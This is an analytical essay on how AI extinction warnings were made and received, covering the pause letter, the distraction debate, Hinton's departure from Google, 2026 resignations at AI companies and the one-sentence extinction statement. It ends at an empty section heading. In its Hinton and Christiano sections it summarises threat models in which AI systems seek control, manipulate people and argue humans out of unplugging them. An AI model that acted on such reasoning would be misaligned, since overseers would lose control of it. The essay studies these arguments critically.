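Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked the less famous signatories what they had meant. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a university course, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signatory from MIT, thinking these people would be more likely to notice a message from someone at their own university. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through a form.

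Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed would expect one. Several disagreed with the text, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons.

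These signatories wanted the letter to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped for regulation and said that regulators would make a difference, but a thousand signatures would not. Baeza-Yates signed despite his objections because he expected the famous names to attract the public's attention.

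Most signatories also did not share what one of them called "the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". They talked about convincing falsehoods, lost jobs, voice-cloning fraud, and a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Vardi said "Doomsday is not upon us" but declined to say whether it was coming. One exception was James Koppel, a programmer, who thought nobody should develop a powerful AI that had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

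Many of them nevertheless accepted part of the reasoning behind the apocalyptic scenario. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, worried about systems that pursue a badly specified objective, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does. But he concluded only that companies should not release systems before engineers understand them, just as a civil engineer would not try out a new kind of bridge on the public.

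Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they approached did not take part, and those with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The sample also included philosophers, lawyers and executives, so the responses cannot be taken as the views of leading machine learning researchers. Even so, they show that a person could sign a letter about losing control of civilisation without expecting that to happen.

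As with the 2015 letter, a signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatory expected an existential catastrophe. Suppose that nine in ten researchers who expect a catastrophe would sign, and six in ten of those who do not. A signature then raises the odds that the signatory expects a catastrophe by a factor of only one and a half. Adding thousands of names does not fix this, because all of them may have signed for other reasons. The signatures are better evidence that many informed people thought companies were releasing AI too quickly, the only point on which all of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents agreed.

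Russell, who signed the letter, told the BBC that advanced AI might threaten human control over civilisation, so he accepted that part of it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI companies, also signed, but wrote that he was not worried about machines soon improving themselves beyond human control. He told *The New York Times* that the letter was "not perfect" but had the right spirit. The institute conceded that its signatories did not all agree with it "a hundred percent". The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, two months later, was a single sentence, which left signatories much less to disagree with.

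### The distraction objection

The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell were horrified to find it cited. On 31 March they published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after she lost her job at Google partly because of the paper.

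They wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that the harms of "so-called AI" are already happening and "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They called it dangerous for people to distract themselves with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

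The critics quoted in Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) also objected to the letter's backers. They were not surprised that such a letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which they called longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. But they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it, evidently fearing that experts would make the claim more believable. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres added that longtermists had caused the AI race themselves by promoting human-level AI as humanity's saviour until billionaires believed them and paid for it.

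The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that exaggerating what language models can do helps the companies that sell them, because it makes those companies look like "creators of otherworldly tools". They also pointed out that a pause on new models would do nothing for people already harmed by existing ones, such as artists whose work companies had used without payment and workers who had filtered toxic material for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour.

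This objection combines three claims: that the catastrophe is imaginary, that describing AI as a mind hides the responsibility of the companies that deploy it, and that warnings of catastrophe distract people from other dangers. The third claim is separate from the other two, because whether a danger is real does not determine whether it distracts people from others. It is also the only one that an experiment on public opinion can test.

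The institute answered that the problems were "not mutually exclusive", and listed measures against present harms that it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, objected to separating present harms from existential risks. She had argued in her research that existing AI could make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous by influencing people's decisions.

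The objection soon spread beyond AI ethics. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper defending public discussion of existential risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later wrote in *Scientific American* that the real threats were harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. None of these critics offered measurements of how much attention the warnings had drawn away from present harms.

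### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In 2024, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

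Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about present harms, and a third about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

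The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection were right about the public, they should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who saw the headlines.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
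|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the objection. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the larger third study, where every estimate was slightly positive. The increase of 0.18 in the first study was the only change in the table that remained significant after the correction. People who read about catastrophe therefore became more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms.

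In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

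A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also noted that Hoes had called existential worries "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had would probably have favored the opposite result. That is a fair reason to trust the finding, but the finding is narrower than the post suggests.

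Participants answered after reading five headlines once. A year of such headlines might have a different effect, and by 2024 even participants who were shown none had lived through a year of warnings. Participants could also report more worry about every risk at once, whereas a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation cannot spend the same grant on both preventing an AI takeover and studying wrongful arrests. The critics were at least as concerned about these institutions as about public opinion, and testing their claim there would require comparing agendas and budgets before and after the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning, so their results cannot show whether Bengio's name would have distracted people more than Musk's.

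## Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023

Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. He gave notice in April 2023, and *The New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. Metz described Hinton's journey from "AI groundbreaker to doomsayer" in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. The story was on the paper's front page the next day, and within about a week Hinton had also spoken to the BBC, CNN, Reuters, *The Spectator* and *MIT Technology Review*. Fortune (2023) compared his campaign to Paul Revere's night ride in 1775 to warn American colonists that British troops were coming. Many people had first heard the argument from celebrities in 2014, but by 2023 the rapper Snoop Dogg was citing Hinton's claim that AI was "not safe", as Fortune also mentioned.

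### What Hinton feared, and what had changed his mind

Much of what Hinton told *The New York Times* concerned risks other than existential risk. He expected false photographs, videos and text to flood the internet, until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He thought AI might replace paralegals, translators and personal assistants, and he feared autonomous weapons. But he also said that future systems might threaten humanity, because AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from their data and people were beginning to let them run code that the systems themselves had written. In a 2025 interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said an AI takeover was the danger he had wanted to warn about. He considered the misuse of AI more urgent, but thought people understood it better.

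On 3 May, Hinton spoke by video to a conference at MIT and explained more fully how AI might take control. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he argued that sooner or later someone would let AI systems set their own subgoals, intermediate aims that help with a larger task. Such a system would quickly realise that gaining control helps with almost any task. If it were also much more intelligent than people, it would be very good at manipulating them, having read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". It would not need a body, because it could persuade people to act for it. Hinton thought humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

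Hinton had no solution. He told Metz that companies should not build larger systems "until they have understood whether they can control it", close to what the pause letter had demanded. But in The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) he said there was no chance of a pause, because China would carry on if Western countries stopped.

Hinton changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained language models on much more data. He told *The Spectator* that he was shocked when Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he had assumed that brains were better and that his programs were feeble imitations. He now suspected that the programs had the better way of learning. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told *MIT Technology Review*, a remark repeated by *Fortune* (2023). He had once expected machines to become more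 intelligent than people in 30 to 50 years or longer, but now said that it might take 20 years, or only five.

### Hinton's argument compared with Hawking's

In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors had compared advanced AI to aliens due in a few decades. Hinton told The Spectator it was as if aliens had already landed and people hadn't noticed "because they speak very good English". Both men worried that people would be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves, but Hinton thought the danger was much closer.

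Hawking had told the BBC that people could not compete with such machines because humans evolve slowly. Hinton gave a different reason, which came from his own field. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a neural network, train each copy on different material, and then share the resulting changes in connection strengths among all of them. Hinton told the BBC, according to Fortune (2023), that it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and all of them instantly knew whatever one of them learned. People cannot share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. A physicist has to explain quantum mechanics in words, and the listener has to work to understand them.

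He also pointed out that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Language models have far fewer, yet by his estimate they know a thousand times as much as any one person. The brain's one great advantage is that it runs on about 30 watts, far less than digital systems use. An article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, singled out this part of the argument. Hinton thought AI was a different form of intelligence from ours, whereas most people feared it would become like human intelligence.

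The comparison gives a better reason than Hawking's for expecting machines to overtake people, and Hinton was unusually well qualified to make it. It does not explain why the machines would then take control. Hinton explained that with the argument about subgoals, which Bostrom had set out nine years earlier. Hawking seems to have reached a similar view by 2017, when, according to Nerlich (2023) in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, he said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence".

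Hinton's other arguments were weaker. He often said he knew of hardly any cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, other than a baby controlling its mother. But clever employees often take orders from less clever employers. He could reply that the difference in intelligence there is small, but then no existing case is much evidence about a very large difference. He also suggested that if several AI systems competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, as happens with viruses, and that being nice to humans might not help it. At present, people decide which systems to copy and prefer useful ones, so this argument works only once people have lost that power.

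When The Spectator pressed Hinton for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, he first declined to give a number. He then offered a "very sloppy" version of an idea from Blaise Pascal, that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50%. The answer depends on how the alternatives are divided. If they were extinction, a loss of control that people survive, and neither of these, extinction would get one chance in three. His 50% therefore expresses ignorance and is not a leading scientist's measurement of the danger.

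### Why reporters found him credible

The Associated Press reported in early May that Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but that the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention". The story appeared in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023).

Reporters gave several reasons for taking Hinton seriously, most obviously that he had helped create the technology. The radio presenter Brooke Gladstone said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that the warnings "hit differently" coming from him for that reason. On another WNYC Studios programme, *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* stressed that Hinton had persisted with neural networks and been right. Hinton played down his importance, telling TMTPost that AI would have arrived just a week or two later without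 him and that the press is almost always wrong to credit one person with a scientific advance. He was still an expert on how neural networks learn, but so were many researchers who were less worried, including LeCun.

Hinton's change of mind also impressed people. By Goldman's reasoning it should have, because a warning is less predictable from someone who used to think the danger remote than from someone who has always feared AI. But the reversal counts against him as a forecaster. If he was right in 2023, he had been wrong for most of his career about how soon machines would rival people. He also told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. His conversion is therefore weaker evidence for the arguments about that risk than it would be if he had studied them for years and rejected them before changing his mind.

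Press reports overstated Hinton's regret. Metz wrote that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, but the words he quoted from Hinton were milder. Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. That same week he told The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets." He thought his decision to work on AI had been wise at the time, even if it turned out to be unfortunate. In 2025 he said he did not feel guilty regret, which comes from doing something one knows to be wrong, and distinguished it from the regret of hindsight. In June 2026, Fortune still described him as having walked out of Google "saying he regretted his life's work".

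Hinton gave up rather little by leaving Google, although resigning in order to speak looks like a sacrifice and so makes a person more believable. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, the job was part-time. He was 75, and he told The Spectator that he was finding technical work harder because he could no longer remember all the details. He later told TMTPost that he "was leaving Google anyway", having always planned to retire at that age, and had only chosen the timing so that he could talk freely to *The New York Times*. Google had not completely silenced him either, since in March, while still employed there, he told the American broadcaster CBS that it was not inconceivable that AI would wipe out humanity.

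On the day the story appeared, Hinton disputed Metz's implication that he had left Google in order to criticise it. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly." He blamed Microsoft for starting a commercial race by adding a chatbot to its search engine, and said Google had held its own chatbots back for as long as it could. He warned about where the technology was going without accusing his employer of misconduct or disclosing any secrets.

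He also told *MIT Technology Review* that he wanted to say good things about Google, and that they would be "much more credible" if he no longer worked there. Leaving made his praise more credible, because people distrust an employee's compliments to the company, but it is less clear that it did the same for his warning. A warning from a serving Google executive would have gone more obviously against the speaker's interest, but some people would have suspected an employee of exaggerating the power of Google's products. His departure removed that suspicion. It also removed what he called the "inevitable self-censorship" of working for any organisation, so the public could at least assume that he was saying all he thought.

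In Google's reply, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the company remained "committed to a responsible approach to A.I." and was learning to understand emerging risks while "innovating boldly". He neither accepted nor disputed the claim about extinction.

Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, but was more optimistic and thought that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. The same report, published by Fortune, quoted Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He called such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and harmful to practical policy. Gomez ran an AI company, Cohere, which gave him a commercial reason to be reassuring. Hinton had invested in Cohere, so his warning could in principle cost him money.

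### Whittaker's criticisms and Hinton's reply

The sharpest criticism came from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She had worked at Google, where she organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build image recognition software for American military drones. She left in 2019. She says the company forced her out, and Google says she chose to go.

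Meredith Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said he was enjoying "the glow" of his penitence but had not supported Gebru, Mitchell and others who took real risks much earlier in their careers. She had not seen him at any rally, and he did not come to her defence or Mitchell's when they lost their jobs. In her view, people will raise concerns only if it is safe, and a senior colleague who keeps quiet when a company punishes someone helps make it unsafe. Mitchell made a similar complaint to the Associated Press about Hinton's decade in a position of power at Google.

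Whittaker also objected to how the public chose whom to believe. She said the earliest and most concrete concerns had come mostly from women, especially Black women and other women of colour, who had been easy to ignore. Now, she said, people were thinking "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

Some of those earlier concerns rested on measurements. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes a study by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, but about white men only 0.8%. Anyone with the software and a set of photographs could check this result, unlike Hinton's prediction, and Goldman would count that in the study's favour.

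When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru, he said her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. Whittaker found this stunning, and said he really meant that those harms were not existential *to him*, a rich man with investments in AI companies. He and Whittaker were partly using "existential" differently, and discrimination is not an existential risk in the technical sense. But people lose jobs, homes and sometimes their freedom because of faulty software, and those losses are serious for them even if humanity survives.

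Hinton did not respond to Fast Company, but he answered Rolling Stone that August. He said that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he had decided not to comment on her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still thought that digital intelligence replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he said these "need to be confronted urgently".

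Whittaker's account of Hinton's silence is a reason to doubt how much courage his warning took, and perhaps to ask why he became so much more outspoken at the end of his career, but it has no bearing on whether machines will escape human control. On that subject, she argued that there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. The remark about consciousness does not address Hinton's argument, just as the sceptics' remarks about sentience in 2015 did not address Bostrom's. Unplugging is a better objection, but Hinton argued in his MIT talk that a sufficiently intelligent machine would talk people out of unplugging it. Whether readers find that convincing depends on how much more intelligent they think machines will become.

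### Whom newspapers quoted about AI

AI scientists seem to have been prominent in Canadian newspapers before 2023. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) draws on coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists who had written it. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times, in 344 articles. Only a few politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, appeared more often than Bengio, Hinton and a handful of other Canadian experts. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI "than the one who is actually making it".

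Dandurand and colleagues describe these scientists as advocates for developing and using AI, with a professional stake in its success. They were not giving warnings. Hawking was the critic the newspapers cited most, with 71 mentions, about a seventh of Bengio's total. The study evidently did not count Musk as a critic, although he appeared more often than Bengio, so Hawking's rank depends partly on how the researchers sorted people. Canadian newspapers also had an obvious reason to quote Canadians. But in Canada, at least, the scientists were already well known before 2023. They stayed in the news but changed what they said, and the change was newsworthy because of the reputation they had gained from years of favourable coverage.

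In Britain, journalists relied more on companies. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, summarises a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which found that nearly 60% of the articles about AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry provided 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. A later review of 30 studies from various countries found that most coverage of AI was positive. Warnings of extinction got a lot of attention in 2014 and 2015, but they were a small part of what people read about AI.

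Brigitte Nerlich, who studies science communication, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, and about 200 in British newspapers, which she used to write a short history. In her account, Martin Rees and Bostrom dominated the early years, and Musk appeared more often from 2015. She headed her entry for 2023 "insiders warn" and named Hinton as a new player.

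Nerlich's history fits the idea that the messenger changed, but she based it on headlines and quotations and did not count who was speaking in each year. Her search would also have missed articles that described the danger in words other than her search terms. Some insiders had given warnings before Hinton left Google, including the 116 specialists, counting Musk, in her entry for 2017, who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. She also found that interest in the subject began to climb around 2017, and she thought advances in machine learning were probably one cause. None of these studies measured newspapers' sources in the same way before and after May 2023, so the size of the change remains uncertain.

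### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

Hinton became still more eminent in 2024, when he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, again for his work on neural networks rather than his predictions. By 2026, however, some of the most widely read warnings were coming from people almost unknown outside the industry.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his announcement: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He called the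 companies' safety work inadequate under that pressure, but not fake. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) put the number of views at 104 million.

Coxon was not famous, so readers had to judge his credibility by his position. In one respect he was a better witness than Hinton, because he was leaving the industry altogether at an age when he had yet to earn most of his money.

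The next day Evan Hubinger, who led alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hinton had said he could not talk about safety without worrying about Google's business while Google paid him. Hubinger said something far more damaging about his own employer's prospects without resigning first. He was giving a personal opinion, but Hopkins observed that nobody at Anthropic had denied what Coxon said.

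David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Like Google's statement about Hinton, this reply described the company's intentions, and it did not address Robinson's point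 that fixing problems after release must sometimes fail.

Unlike Hawking and Musk, Coxon and Robinson had seen how decisions were made, and their testimony is strongest on that subject. A pretraining researcher knows how fast models are improving, and someone who wrote safety reports knows how much time there was to write them. Neither has any special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would kill people, and Hubinger's 10% is a judgement that nobody can check. People who resign in alarm are also not typical of the staff. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, introduced Robinson as the latest employee to quit over safety. A run of such departures can look like a consensus because colleagues who are content rarely announce that they are staying.

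On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an appeal to safety-minded employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had never taken a job at a large technology company. If many people followed his advice, more of them would be free to speak as Hinton was. But there would be fewer people like Hubinger, who can describe a company's current work because they are still doing it, while the knowledge of those who leave quickly goes out of date.

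Hinton also helped to publicise other people's warnings. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists him as the host of three evenings in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November, with Paul Christiano as the lecturer. Christiano had helped to develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. The line under Wells's headline put this more strongly, having him say that AI would probably kill most of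 us.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called both Hinton and Christiano AI pioneers. The headlines of Nichols (2026), *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, and Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identified Christiano by his new board position. Constantin also quoted him as saying that AI companies should stop some of their research on algorithms "right now". Christiano's expertise came from years of alignment research rather than his new board seat, but the headlines made clear that he, unlike Hawking, was warning about an industry he helped to oversee.

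## The extinction statement of May 2023 and the split among leading researchers

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after the news that Hinton had left Google, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Neither the 2015 open letter nor the pause letter had used the word "extinction".

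### Why the statement was one sentence long

David Krueger, Bengio's former doctoral student and by then a professor at Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence, which he hoped would attract broader agreement than a letter. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, similarly told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to propose a long list of measures because that "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

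The organisers also wanted worried experts to find out about each other. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the list of names should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share it, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else does too. Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", because many of their colleagues spoke about their fears only in private. Russell had said much the same about his senior colleagues in 2015.

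The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date, remedy or account of how AI might cause extinction. Hinton, who gave a "very sloppy" estimate of 50% that month, could sign it, and so could someone who put the chance at 1% and considered even that risk too high. A signature is therefore much stronger evidence than in the two earlier letters that the signatory takes extinction seriously, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

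The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Howard and Narayanan complained about this vagueness the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the executives should shut down their data centres and the researchers should call for the systems' elimination. They inferred that most signatories thought the danger was some way off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance. They thought harms that AI was already causing should come first.

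Their conclusion does not necessarily follow, because an executive could fear an early catastrophe and carry on anyway, since a company that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors. Coxon gave this explanation for his colleagues' behaviour when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026. A distant danger can also be urgent if people need decades to prepare for it, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom had argued.

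### Who signed it

The centre first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and employees of the big AI companies then began to sign. More than 350 people had signed when it came out, including over 100 AI professors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described Hinton and Bengio as the two most-cited computer scientists. It also listed signatories who had written standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre's staff checked every signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the forged names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

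After the statement, critics could no longer object, as Ramez Naam had in 2015, that no AI researchers were giving the warning. People also no longer had to search for worried researchers, as Scott Alexander had. Horvitz and Selman signed the statement even though they had reassured the public in 2015. They may not have changed their minds, since Horvitz had said in 2015 that such scenarios deserved study even if they were improbable.

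The centre's web page lists leading signatories as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group, and Altman and Gates are in the second. The organisers evidently expected readers to care about the difference. Gates signed the statement, yet in July 2023 he was telling people that the outlook was not as grim as some thought, which shows how little the statement commits its signatories to.

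The statement disproved the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, but it did not show that most were, because a list of supporters cannot show how many researchers would have refused to sign. LeCun did not sign, and neither did any of the leaders of Meta, where he worked. Bengio's Mila colleagues Lajoie and Sridhar disagreed with him in print, arguing in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* against concentrating on a rogue superintelligence.

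The centre's press release began with the words "Top AI Scientists Warn", but newspaper headlines emphasised the executives. Roose's headline credited "industry leaders", and The Spokesman-Review published *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. Popular Science, which had told readers in 2015 that AI researchers knew better than Gates, now published *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Reporters had presented a letter signed by researchers in 2015 as a warning from Hawking and Musk, and they now presented the researchers' 2023 statement as a warning from the industry. This made it easier to attack the signatories' motives.

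### Publicity and favourable rules

Critics suspected that the executives' warnings were a form of advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited an earlier argument by the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for a company head such as Altman. Customers who hear that a program might overpower humanity may assume that it is capable enough for business tasks such as handling insurance claims.

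They also suspected the executives of wanting rules that would protect large companies. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the risks of AI justified government intervention, and he supported compulsory licences for the makers of the most advanced models. A company with plenty of lawyers and safety staff can meet licence conditions more easily than a start-up or a university group. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The Los Angeles Times compared the executives to Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then gained a say in writing it. Lazar and colleagues compared them to a Prometheus who expected to make money from fire and also run the fire brigade.

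This objection fits Altman, Hassabis and Amodei best, but it also applies to many of the scientists. Of the first 50 people on the centre's web page, 29 are labelled "AI Scientists", and 12 of those 29 listed a job at a company developing AI. According to The Spokesman-Review, 38 of the original signatories worked at Google DeepMind. The climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former disarmament chief at the United Nations, had no AI to sell, but they also had no particular expertise in it. The university professors, such as Bengio and Russell, were experts and had no company to promote. Hinton had left Google but still had an investment in the AI company Cohere.

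The magazine Undark extended the charge to academics, arguing that scientists who convince the public of AI's power also convince it that their own work is important. Academics do compete for money. In October 2023 Hinton, Bengio and 22 others proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and some of that would presumably have gone to universities. But professors can also attract grants by promising cures for diseases, without saying that their work might kill people. No academic stood to gain anything comparable to the market share that a licensing system might protect for OpenAI or Google. Without any company employees, the centre's list would still have included the two most-cited computer scientists.

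The executives also had a defence against the charge that they were using fear to sell AI. Altman had written in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Legg, another signatory, was on Alexander's list that year. Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, also had a great deal to gain from enthusiasm about AI. If fear sold it, they should have been spreading fear too, but all three dismissed the danger.

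Neither point settles the matter, because a sincere belief can also be convenient. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found fear less useful once OpenAI was famous and governments were considering laws. Undark also noted that he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. That fits the suspicion that he wanted only rules that suited him, but he could also have believed in the danger and still disliked those particular rules.

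Critics were still making this objection three years later. When Hubinger said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, many people saw either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported. His employer, Anthropic, was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hubinger had also written that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which would be a strange thing to say if he were trying to attract investors.

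### LeCun's case

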